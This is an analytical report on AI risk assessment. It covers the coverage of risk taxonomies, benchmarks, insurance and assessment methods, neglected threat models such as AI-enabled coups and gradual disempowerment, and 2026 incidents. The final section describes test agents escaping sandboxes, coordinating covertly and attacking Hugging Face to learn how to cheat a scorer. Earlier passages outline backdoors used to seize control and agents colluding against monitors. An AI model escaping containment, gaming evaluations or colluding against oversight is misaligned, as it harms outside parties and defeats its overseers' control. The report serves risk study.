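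The loss of control figure also overstates coverage. Of the 844 questions counted, 813 are labeled "misalignment", and most of those test whether a model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model could answer them correctly and still hide its actions from a supervisor.

There are about 18,000 more labels than questions, so some questions count more than once. For example, 1,353 questions about encouraging illegal acts count towards both the CBRN and the cyber totals. The study's list also covers only part of the Code. It has 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies, while the final Code has 14 and 10, and it leaves out the Code's 13 features of a model's tools, release and surroundings. A question-and-answer test could hardly measure some of these, such as how many people use a model or how well their society would cope if the model failed.

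The CBRN figure may also understate what developers do. The survey of company documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used a test listed as SecureBio. The six benchmarks include neither that test nor the confidential tests that outside organisations run for developers. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge the confidential tests but say they are concerned with the evidence that companies make public. Their finding is persuasive on that narrower point. A company that cited only these six benchmarks would have shown almost nothing about whether its model could help with a weapon or escape control.

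The share of benchmark questions about a risk mostly reflects where benchmark designers put their effort. An assessor might learn more about one CBRN threat from seventeen well-chosen questions than from thousands of careless ones, and the number of questions doesn't show how many different threats they test. A more recent project, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), sorts benchmark results by systemic risk and shows which benchmarks contribute to each score. It also lets users change how the results are combined, so they can check whether a ranking depends on one choice. But public benchmark questions may have been in the models' training data, which makes the scores hard to interpret however well they are organised.

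### What insurers will pay for

An insurer must pay when a threat it covers occurs, so its exclusions have direct financial consequences. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusion clauses. Three people coded each of the 1,430 combinations, using language models to help find and check sources. The insurer publicly claimed to cover the threat in 17.0% of the combinations and excluded it in 6.4%. In another 8.9%, the policy was "silent": it neither included nor excluded the threat, so a court might have to decide. The remaining 67.8% were irrelevant or had too little public evidence.

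If we count only the 461 combinations where there is some public position, the share that insurers claim to cover rises to 52.7%. The first figure is low partly because six of the 26 items are exclusions or expected exclusions. Even if all the other products covered every threat, the total could not exceed 77%.

Coverage of individual threats is more informative than either percentage. Insurers say that nine products cover copyright and other intellectual property claims, and that eight cover hallucination. None of them says it covers "shadow AI", where employees use AI tools without permission, or the combined losses if one widely used model failed and thousands of insured companies made claims at once. A hospital and a haulage firm might each have a claim under their own policies, but insurers depend on most customers not claiming at the same time.

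Leung and colleagues accepted insurers' public descriptions as accurate because the contracts themselves are mostly private, so they treat the share of affirmative cover as an upper limit. Their list comes largely from catalogues of security threats, so it has ten entries about add-on skills for AI agents and only one in its systemic group. Some entries overlap heavily, which gives them extra weight in the total. For example, two kinds of prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions to a model) nearly always occur together.

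Insurance coverage also differs from the coverage an assessor needs. An insurer can exclude a threat after studying it closely and finding it too dangerous to price, or include a threat it has barely examined because a competitor covers it. The study is therefore much better evidence of who would bear a loss than of who has analysed the threat.

### What a full score would mean

The five studies all produce scores or rankings, but 100%, or the top mark, would mean something different in each.

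| Study | What it scores | Main result | What a full score would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository (2024 version) | Published lists, against 23 subdomains | 34% on average, 70% at best | The document names a risk in every subdomain |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, governance map | Over 1,000 official documents, against 24 subdomains | Much on security, little on AI welfare or concentrated power | The document discusses every subdomain specifically, in several sentences |
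| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks, against criteria for identifying risks | 16% median, 47% with best practices combined | The framework makes every commitment in full |
| Prandi and colleagues | 194,955 test questions, against four EU risks | 0.4% to 88.2% | Every question has some link to the risk |
| Leung and colleagues | 26 insurance products, against 55 threats | 17% claimed cover | Unreachable, because some of the products are exclusions |

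Although both figures are near 17%, they therefore don't show that insurers cover AI threats about as well as developers identify them. A low score is also not always a failure, since a law on medical devices could ignore most of the 24 subdomains and still do its job well. Omissions are harder to justify in an assessment that claims to show a model is safe for society.

Every list in these studies also comes from earlier documents, so it has the same gaps. If none of the MIT repository's 74 sources mentions people ignoring flood warnings because of telephone fraud, no document scores lower for leaving it out. The list of insurance threats relies on security catalogues, and the benchmark study relies on the EU Code.

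### Naming a risk and testing for it

Under the 2024 repository's scoring rule, a safety report with one sentence on each of the 24 MIT subdomains would score 100%, while a report with 200 pages on cyberattacks and nothing else would score about 4%. A government worried about its power grid would learn far more from the second report.

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), of the AI auditing firm Eticas, argue in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that almost all AI risk taxonomies stop at naming risks. They follow one risk, that a model reveals personal information, from its name to a test result. Seven outside frameworks list this risk in some form. In the test, the text the model is working with contains an email address, and the tester tries to get the model to disclose it. An early version of GPT-4 never disclosed the address when given no examples, but did so in 51% of trials when given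 one example of a model disclosing an address, and in 84% when given three.

An assessor who reported only the first test could truthfully say they had covered privacy and found no problem. Averaging the three results would give 45%, which would hide both the good default behaviour and how quickly it breaks down. Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade the model on its worst result and note whether the failure appears in one test or several.

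They also separate the ways the same risk can occur. A model might reveal an address that someone just typed in, one that it memorised during training, or one that belongs to another customer of the same service. Their method tests for the first two and leaves a visible blank for the third, so readers can see that the risk is only partly covered. This is a good practice that other assessors could adopt with little effort.

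The figures in this example come from a published benchmark on an old model, not from an audit of a product in use, and the thresholds for each grade are a first attempt. Eticas keeps most of its other tests and thresholds private, so outsiders can check how it grades this one risk but not how it grades most of the taxonomy's other 69 subcategories.

### How do assessment methods compare?

An assessor who wants broad coverage also has to choose a method. Wisakanto and colleagues have compared the main ones, rating each high, medium or low on nine criteria. Their project page, *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, sets out the criteria, which include how much of the threat surface a method covers and whether it gives assessors systematic guidance on where to look. Others include how well a method predicts future risk, whether it considers severity, and whether it allows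 for safeguards failing.

The paper concludes that many current methods are weak on coverage and that no method does well on everything. It rates its own method, probabilistic risk assessment, as the most balanced and describes the weaknesses it finds in the others.

| Method | What determines where assessors look | Main limit on coverage, according to Wisakanto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmarks | A fixed set of test cases | Narrow cases in controlled settings miss much of what a system may do in use |
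| Model evaluations | Harm scenarios chosen in advance | Few scenarios, and little on effects that spread through society |
| Red teaming | Testers' attempts to provoke failures | No systematic way to cover the range of threats |
| Scaling policies (frontier safety frameworks) | Broad risk categories set by the developer | Narrow threat models, mostly misuse and particular technical capabilities |
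| Safety cases | The claim that a system is safe in a stated setting | The setting may be narrower than the one where people use the system |
| Audits | The part of a company or system under review | Usually a small set of threat models; broad audits are very expensive |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | A taxonomy of a system's features and the parts of life it could harm | Predefined categories may narrow assessors' thinking, and unforeseen risks may escape it |

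Safety cases are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that an AI medical assistant is safe because a nurse checks every dose it proposes. If the hospital later drops the check on night shifts, the argument may still be valid when a nurse checks every dose, but it no longer covers patients at night.

Benchmarks, evaluations and red teaming can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a failed attempt does not prove that it can't, because someone else might succeed with a better prompt or better tools. Even after testing for a threat, an assessor may therefore have only a lower bound on the danger. According to Wisakanto and colleagues, red teaming also becomes harder as models learn to recognise tests and adapt to them.

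All the ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. The authors designed one of the methods, and the criteria they chose favour what it was built to do. The nine criteria do not include cost, although the authors concede that a thorough probabilistic assessment takes a lot of time and expertise. A small company that could afford only a benchmark would rank the methods differently.

A more basic problem with rating a method's coverage is that a method sets out what assessors should do, but coverage depends on what they examine. A hurried probabilistic assessment might look at three threat models, and a well-funded red team might try forty. The rating for guidance makes more sense because a taxonomy either prompts assessors to consider a part of society or doesn't, though assessors still have to follow the prompt.

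A table of ratings also makes the methods look more separate than they are. Suppose a red team gets past a model's safety filter in 30% of its attempts. Wisakanto and colleagues would use that figure as partial evidence for one step in a misuse pathway, after checking how closely the test resembled real use. They would still need to estimate the other steps, such as whether a criminal could act on the model's answer. A safety case can also supply claims about safeguards for assessors to test. Because a probabilistic assessment uses results from the other methods, it may look broad but have strong evidence for only a few steps and expert guesses for the rest.

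### Why coverage has to come first

Comparing methods before settling what they should cover goes wrong, as in this invented example. Teams A and B assess the same model, using methods A and B respectively. Both estimate its expected harm over a year in the same unit, multiplying the severity of each harm by its likelihood. Team A covers three threat models, and Team B covers those three and five more.

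| Threat model | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological attack | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Cyberattack on a water supply | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Loss of control over an AI agent | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total for the shared three** | **0.9** | **0.7** |
| Tailored fraud | Not assessed | 0.5 |
| Loss of junior jobs and training | Not assessed | 0.3 |
| Valid insurance claims abandoned | Not assessed | 0.3 |
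| People ignoring genuine flood warnings | Not assessed | 0.2 |
| Accidental power cuts | Not assessed | 0.1 |
| **Total for everything assessed** | **0.9** | **2.1** |

Method A's total risk estimate for the model is less than half of method B's, but its estimate for the three threats that both teams assessed is 0.2 higher. Method B's total is still 1.2 higher because team B assessed five extra threats, which add 1.4.

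The mistake is easy to make because a threat left out of a total counts as zero. Team A's 0.9 therefore counts fraud as harmless, though the team never claimed it was. If a regulator allowed no more than 1.0 unit of expected harm, the model would pass under method A and fail under method B. A developer who could choose the method would have a reason to choose the one that covers fewer threats.

Averages do not solve the problem. Method A gives 0.30 per threat model and method B about 0.26, which happens to match their order on the three threat models they share. But team B could lower its average by adding ten trivial threats, without changing its other estimates. Team A could make its estimate for biological attacks look less alarming in the same way.

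To hold coverage fixed and still include team B's five extra threats, the regulator could compare the methods on the three shared threats and then ask team A to assess the other five. If team A's estimates were higher than team B's by the same proportion throughout, team A would put the five at 1.8 and the total at 2.7. That is only a guess, because a method that gives high estimates for weapons may give low ones for jobs. Adding the figures also assumes that the threats do not overlap, which is doubtful for fraud and ignored warnings if people ignore the warnings because of the fraud.

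The regulator needs each team's list as well as its total to make such a comparison. The tool from Wisakanto and colleagues would help because it counts the assessed scenarios by severity and likelihood and keeps a log of the reasoning behind each estimate. A reader could use the log to find the scenarios that two assessments share.

Even if the two teams used the same names for threats, they could be estimating different things. Under "cyberattack on a water supply", team A might include only attacks that a model carries out without human oversight, as the American state laws do, while team B also includes attacks by a gang that uses the model to write its code. The teams would have to agree on who acts, by what steps and who suffers before they could compare their estimates of 0.3 and 0.2.

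## Which threat models are most often left out, and why?

Short lists of threat models tend to leave out five: a small group using AI to concentrate power, institutions that gradually stop depending on people, failures among interacting AI agents, damage to the ways a society works out what is true, and harms that seem tolerable individually but accumulate or trigger one another. None of these is among the four risks that every signatory of the EU Code must assess, or in the definition of catastrophic risk used in California, New York and Illinois. "Structural risk" is a common label for such threats, but it fits some of them badly. It suits a state that stops needing its taxpayers, which might take decades, better than a coup, which has a culprit and can be over in a night.

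### Concentration of power

A president who wants to cancel an election needs officers to close the polling stations, officials to sign the orders and technicians to shut down the opposition's websites. Any of them can refuse or warn a journalist. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies use internally, argues that very capable AI could remove this obstacle by letting a few people do what used to take many conspirators. Its scenario begins with an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's next model.

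*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers what very rapid AI progress might bring, adds several ways in which such a group could gain control of an army. Together, the two works suggest a pathway like this:

1. A company builds a system well ahead of anything that the public or the government can use.
2. A few people in the company can use it for anything they like, and nobody checks what they ask for.
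3. Ministries and armed forces hand over more of their work to AI systems.
4. The group takes control of those systems through hidden instructions, a backdoor, a cyberattack or political pressure.
5. The group seizes the government, and no longer needs the cooperation of the officers and officials who might have refused.

The plotters could also be outsiders who stole the model, or politicians who already control part of the state.

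Power could also become concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two groups on the same path of economic growth, with one further along. If one country is a year ahead of another and both economies double every four years, the leader's economy is always about 19% larger. But if growth speeds up, so that successive doublings take four years, two years and one year, the same one-year lead makes the leader's economy twice as large as the other's by year seven. The leader could then make its advantage permanent, for example by filing patents on a huge scale or shaping international rules while its influence lasts.

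The evidence for all this is indirect because both works rely on hypothetical scenarios and on how coups and monopolies work now. They make a better case that the pathway is possible than that it is likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* refers readers to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for a fuller account of how a small group could use AI to seize power.

Legal definitions make it easy to overlook the use of AI to seize or keep power. A bloodless coup might cause few of the deaths, injuries or property losses that the American state laws count, and their exemption for lawful federal activity could cover much of what an elected leader does to stay in office. The EU Code mentions concentration of power only as an example of other risks to consider. Any company that writes its own list also faces the awkward task of including its own executives as possible culprits.

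Constitutions, courts and competition authorities exist to prevent coups, but they mostly respond to what they can see, and the first two steps of the pathway happen inside a company. An assessor could ask how many people can use the strongest model without leaving a record, whether one person acting alone can change its instructions, and whether it would obey a command that an insider had hidden in it. Critics can fairly say that software companies have no business forecasting coups, but an assessor can answer these questions without taking a view on politics.

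Adding AI-enabled coups also need not take attention away from loss of control, because the two threats share some steps. Plotters who relied on AI to seize a government would have to trust it with weapons and communications, and would have few people left to check what it was doing. If the AI had aims of its own, the plotters would have made it much easier for the AI to take control itself.

### Gradual disempowerment

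*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a threat model that doesn't require anyone to seize power. It starts from the observation that people influence the economy, culture and the state both deliberately, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and as a side effect of being needed. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A society that ignored its people's basic needs would soon have trouble functioning.

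AI could weaken this dependence even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Suppose a government gets half its revenue from taxes on wages and a tenth from AI companies, and twenty years later these shares have swapped. The finance minister can afford either to train nurses or to expand the power supply for data centres. At the start, a sick and poorly trained workforce would have cost the government a lot of revenue. By the end, it would lose more if a data centre moved abroad. The minister may still choose the nurses because she is decent or because voters insist, but that is no longer the better choice for revenue.

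Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters might be unable to insist on their interests, because the other institutions people might use to defend themselves would be weakening at the same time. AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and AI systems might write much of what voters read. Some remedies would also only shift the problem. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would keep people fed and housed but leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

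The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but have little say over where the economy and the state are going. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities such as land and energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction. This is the least certain part of their argument because it requires every institution to keep drifting the same way for a long time with nobody able to reverse it.

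The main evidence is historical. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers tended to extend schooling and political rights, and states that live on oil revenue tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, since it has earned a fortune from oil and remained a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil and still needs its people as soldiers, officials and workers. This suggests that good institutions can survive the loss of one kind of dependence on citizens, but we have no example of a state that no longer depends on them at all.

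Short lists omit gradual disempowerment partly because there would be no incident to report. Each step toward it is legal, and many would be popular. It also falls outside the EU Code's loss of control category, since people might still be able to direct, modify and shut down every model. Kulveit and colleagues also admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it, so a company that listed it would have no safeguard to describe.

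A harder objection is that people have worried about machines replacing them since the industrial revolution, and have mostly ended up with better jobs. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex ones. AI might be able to do the complex tasks too. The argument depends mainly on whether it will do nearly all of them, and more cheaply than people. If a large group of jobs stays with people permanently, because customers want a human or the law requires one, the argument is much weaker.

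Early evidence could also mislead assessors. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do everything. An assessor watching wages for warning signs might therefore be most confident just before they fell. Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures, including AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. A statistics office could collect these figures every year, whether or not anyone had released a new AI model.

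### Failures among interacting agents

Developers mostly test a model alone, but customers may deploy it alongside thousands of agents that belong to other people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes three ways such groups can fail.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together | Two cars make way for an ambulance by blocking each other |
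| Conflict | Agents with different goals end up with a result that leaves some worse off than necessary and benefits nobody | Fishing fleets empty a lake |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people need them to compete or to check one another | Two petrol stations' pricing software keeps prices high |

The harm arises in a similar way in each case. A developer tests a model and finds nothing wrong, many customers adopt that model or a competing one, and their agents begin to respond to one another faster than people can follow. Because the harm comes from the interaction between agents, inspecting any one of them more closely might not reveal it.

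To study miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on different driving rules. One learned American rules, under which drivers move right for emergency vehicles, and the other learned Indian rules, under which they move left. The two trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while ordinary versions failed in 2 of 40. The researchers chose rules that clash, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often real cars would block an ambulance. But the experiment shows that training two systems correctly for their own surroundings can make them worse at coordinating with each other.

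As an example of conflict, suppose five companies each send an AI agent to manage their fishing in a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, they can fish indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, which grow to 50, and the agents empty the lake in the second month. But in the first month, an agent that takes 15 tonnes serves its owner better than one that takes 10. Hammond and colleagues report similar behaviour in GovSim, a 2024 benchmark that put 15 language models in charge of shared fisheries, pastures and pollution limits. Even the best model sustained the resource in only 54% of runs, though newer models may do better.

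Pricing software can learn that undercutting a rival doesn't pay, without anyone telling it to collude. In 2017, many German petrol stations began to use software that adjusts prices automatically, and studies found that it raised profit margins by 28% in local markets with two competitors. This is probably the strongest evidence for any of the three failures, because the effect appeared in an ordinary market and drivers paid for it. Collusion could also defeat safeguards in which one AI system watches another. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted together in the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face.

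Recent research is more mixed on how serious these problems are. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study of more than 1,600 runs by groups of AI agents, which traced 79% of the failures to poor specification or coordination rather than to the underlying models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also calls misalignment between agents a dominant type of failure, but it seems to rely on the same study, so the two are not independent evidence. Some of the 79% began with badly specified tasks rather than poor coordination. The study measured failures to finish a task, which usually waste time and money without harming society.

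*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tests coordination more directly, by pairing language models on tasks that each could solve alone. Some pairs fail because the models don't ask each other for information, or because they invent facts that neither of them stated. The paper finds that a simple change to the instructions can fix these kinds of failures. Anyone who runs both agents can make such a change, but it helps less when the agents belong to rival companies, since neither company can rewrite the other's instructions.

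Hammond and colleagues largely accept that miscoordination will fade as models get smarter, since better communication helps agents that want the same thing. They don't expect the same for conflict or collusion, where greater skill may help an agent take more of a shared resource or hide an agreement from regulators. A developer who waits for a better model would therefore solve only part of the problem.

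Risk assessments leave these threats out mostly for practical reasons. When Hammond and colleagues wrote their report, groups of advanced agents were rare outside tightly controlled settings such as warehouses, and researchers still had many problems to solve with single agents. A developer also can't know which other agents its model will meet, but it can test the model against copies of itself and against the most widely used competitors, which would cover many of the likely encounters. *Colosseum* (2026) audits collusion among agents that are supposed to share a goal and can communicate through many channels, whereas earlier studies mostly looked for collusion in competitive markets and simplified games. The EU Code lists interaction with other AI systems as a possible source of risk, so a signatory already has a reason to run such tests.

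### Damage to shared knowledge

Lists that include manipulation may seem to cover public reasoning as well, but people can lose the ability to agree on facts without anyone fooling them. Suppose a local newspaper receives a video of a factory emptying waste into a river. Before she watches it, the editor thinks there is one chance in ten that the factory does this. If it does, there is a 50% chance that someone would film it and send her the video. If it doesn't, there is a 1% chance that someone would send her a fake. The probability that the factory is guilty is then:

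(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 85%

A few years later, anyone with a grudge can make a convincing video in ten minutes, and the chance of receiving a fake about an innocent factory has risen to 25%. The same calculation now gives about 18%. The editor reasons correctly, decides not to publish, and the river stays polluted. No one has believed a false claim, and the people who made the fakes about other factories weren't trying to protect this one.

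The pathway therefore starts with convincing fakes that are easy to make. The people and institutions that check evidence then need more time for each check, or stop trusting types of evidence they used to rely on. As a result, true warnings and accusations have less effect, and people settle disputes by loyalty or guesswork. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this "epistemic insecurity" and describes a private version, in which people can no longer be sure that a message from a friend or relative is genuine. The ignored flood warnings in the earlier telephone example show the same damage.

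Loss of public trust needs a separate entry from election manipulation. In the election threat model that Bernardi and colleagues describe, someone uses AI to create false material, voters believe it, and political instability follows. Their suggested remedies include a transparent investigation and, in an extreme case, a new election. Both depend on the public accepting what the investigators find. If people no longer trust investigations, a country could catch the manipulator and still be unable to settle who won.

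There is some evidence that AI systems' output can spread through the public and influence later AI systems. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on an emotional and hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. They consider the actual harm small. The case is good evidence that a pattern can spread from one company's model to another's through the public, but it doesn't show that false beliefs spread this way or that public reasoning has got worse.

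Developers leave this threat out partly because they have no measurement of it. They can test how often a model persuades someone in a conversation, but no test of a model would show how much editors trust video. The EU Code defines harmful manipulation as strategic, which excludes fakes made by many unconnected people for their own reasons.

Sceptics can point out that societies have coped with forged letters and doctored photographs. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people learn to handle new media, as they did with spam, but describe the process as slow and painful. They worry that AI will produce new kinds of deception faster than people can get used to them. There isn't much evidence yet on whether it will.

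A more troubling objection is that somebody would have to judge how well the public reasons, and a government or company with that job might use it to police opinion. Kulveit and colleagues give this worry some support by warning that letting states control culture would weaken democratic accountability. But an assessor can measure a good deal without judging people's views on controversial topics such as immigration or taxes. A county could check how many households act on a genuine flood warning, and a newspaper could record how long it takes to verify a video.

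### Harms that add up or set one another off

Most discussions of existential risk from AI focus on one decisive event, such as a takeover by an extremely capable system. Kasirzadeh proposes an "accumulative" alternative, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. She draws on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to trace how a small disturbance spreads and grows until it crosses a threshold beyond which the whole system changes.

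Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake material has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals can hijack household devices to attack power grids, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes others worse. For example, surveillance makes citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. The scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows how these problems could combine but is not evidence that they will in 2040.

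Small risks can add up to a large one. If an assessor accepts fifty independent threats because each has only a 1% chance of happening in a decade, the chance that at least one of them happens is about 40%. That chance could be higher or lower if the threats were connected, and connections can also change how bad the result is.

Suppose that a city's electricity, telephones and card payments each fail on one day in a hundred. People manage because when one service fails, the other two usually still work. If the failures are independent, all three happen on the same day about once in 2,700 years. Now suppose the three companies adopt the same AI model, and half of each company's failures come from faults in the model that hit all three at once. Each service still fails on one day in a hundred, so assessing each company separately would show no change, but the city now loses all three services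 on almost two days a year.

A short list of threats makes accumulative harm hard to see, because assessors compare each threat with a threshold separately. The single-incident rule in the American state laws has a similar effect. Researchers have contributed to the problem by dividing the subject. AI ethics researchers mostly study injustice and harms that are already happening, while AI safety researchers mostly try to anticipate what more capable systems could do. Accumulative harm starts as a problem of the kind ethics researchers study and develops into one of the kind safety researchers study.

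Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, tried to measure how far apart the two fields are. They collected 3,555 papers from both, published up to July 2025, and used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field's concerns and combined them with its own. They classified 95.4% as disengaged. That doesn't necessarily show an unwillingness to engage, since a paper on biased lending software has no particular reason to discuss rogue AI. But only 59 papers engaged seriously with the disagreements and looked for common ground, so few people seem to be studying where the two sets of risks meet.

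The accumulative hypothesis is also hard to test. Kasirzadeh leaves to other work the question of how much erosion would bring a society to its threshold. Ten years without a collapse would be consistent both with a society that is still weakening and with one that has adapted. An assessor could also imagine almost any small harm as the first step towards the end of civilisation, and could not examine every such scenario.

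Assessors can still test narrower claims, such as whether the electricity, telephone and payment companies use the same model, whether two safeguards depend on the same overworked team, and whether shops could take cash for a week. In the city example, checking the first of these would have revealed the problem without anyone having to imagine the particular fault. It would also have suggested a fairly cheap remedy, which is for one of the companies to keep a different system in reserve.

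### Should developers assess these risks?

Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their paper for Google DeepMind because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create alone. No company can redesign a country's tax system or restore the public's trust in evidence. If twenty developers each forecast the labour market, they would also duplicate work, and each would have a commercial reason to make the figures look good.

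Advanced models get cheaper, which Bernardi and colleagues give as another reason to look beyond developers. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Even if one developer had kept such a model private for fear of damaging public debate, people could have got a similar one elsewhere.

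Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend isn't enough to keep institutions working for people. Hammond and colleagues object to testing models in isolation when they will soon have to interact with one another. If either group is right, an assessment that covers only what a single model can do will understate the risk to society, however well it is done.

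Much of this disagreement comes from confusing whether a threat belongs in an assessment of risk to society with who should assess it. A threat's place in the assessment depends on how likely and how severe it is, while the choice of assessor depends on who has the evidence and the skill, and who can be trusted with the answer. Shah and colleagues make a good case about who should do the work. Their paper is a plan for a developer's technical work, and it does not imply that structural risks are small. They say that these risks are "much harder for an AI developer to address", but they expect some of their methods to help. For instance, if developers learn to train models towards any chosen target, regulators could set standards that are too vague to write as exact rules.

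Flood planning in a river valley shows how the work could be shared. A builder who puts up one house adds very little water to the river and can't tell whether the town downstream will flood. The council can work that out, but only if each builder reports how much ground the new roofs and driveways will cover. It would make no sense to leave houses out of the flood assessment just because no single builder could prevent a flood, or to ask every builder to model the whole valley.

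AI developers have a similar kind of local knowledge, and somebody else would have to supply the rest of the knowledge for each of the five threat models.

| Threat model | What developers could report | What others would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | Who can use the strongest models without restrictions | How far ministries and armed forces depend on one supplier |
| Gradual disempowerment | Which kinds of work and decisions customers hand over | How much income, tax revenue and political influence still depends on people |
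| Interacting agents | How a model behaves with copies of itself and with common rivals | How agents from many companies behave in a real market |
| Damage to shared knowledge | How often people use a model to imitate real people or events | Whether the public acts on true warnings, and how long checks take |
| Accumulated harms | Which essential services rely on the same model | Whether those services could fail together, and what reserves exist |

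A public body could do the work in the last column once a year and let every developer use the results. This would address the complaint about cost and be more consistent than separate guesses from each company. But the body would need the information in the middle column, and a developer that has ruled these threats out of scope has little reason to collect it. Leaving the assessment to governments is therefore reasonable only if a particular agency has agreed to do it and can get the data.

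Concentration of power is the one threat model for which leaving the assessment to the government may not be safe. The people who could misuse a very capable model include the executives who control it and the officials who buy it, so a company or government doing the assessment would be judging itself or a close partner. An auditor who answers to the legislature, or an outside evaluator with access to the company's records, would have less to gain from finding that the risk is low.

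## Did the incidents and tests of 2026 fall inside the lists?

Several events in 2026 give a rough test of the lists. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had breached outside organisations during tests, and an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In November, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, reported that four popular chatbots had given its staff usable material for planning attacks.

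The incidents and tests of 2026 can show whether someone following the lists would have looked for the right threats. That depends on whether a list named the threat, whether the list applied at that stage of the model's life cycle, and whether anyone had analyzed the pathway to harm. Because none of these events was a catastrophe, they can't show that a list of catastrophic risks missed one.

| Event | Was the threat named? | Was the stage in scope? | Had anyone considered the pathway? |
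|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Yes, as cyberattacks and loss of control | Partly. OpenAI's framework required safeguards before release, and during development only at its highest threshold | Partly. OpenAI had planned for agents trying to reach the internet, but not for hundreds of them cooperating |
| Breaches during tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google | Yes, as cyberattacks | Meta's framework covers development; the other two concentrate on release and internal use | Unclear |
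| OpenAI agent opens Medicare files | As loss of privacy on broad lists; probably too small for the short ones | Under OpenAI's framework, only if the model was on release or at the highest threshold | Unclear |
| Chatbots help the GAO plan a bombing | Not on most short lists | Yes, the chatbots were on the market | Yes, since all four had safeguards against such requests |
| Chatbots help the GAO plan a physical attack on the power grid | Most short lists name only cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, for the same reason |

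### How the July attack happened

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. Agents that got stuck found flaws in a shared server that supplied them with software, and they used the server to leave one another messages and reach the internet. The model behind most of this activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

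Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and they say these agents are often unreliable.

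The agents were trying to cheat. They had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to reject any answer they had not obtained legitimately. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. The damage was far below any threshold for catastrophe, but the agents attacked a real company without anyone telling them to.

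### What OpenAI had already seen

A list of threat labels would have covered this attack. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked cybersecurity, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed long-range autonomy among the areas still under study. OpenAI had also designed its research network to block unauthorised internet traffic, so someone had considered that agents might get out.

The company had not expected separate test runs to coordinate, although evidence that they could had been building up for two months. The technical report gives the sequence:

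- On 8 May, an agent in training could not open the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, and tried to break into the software server.
- On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file.
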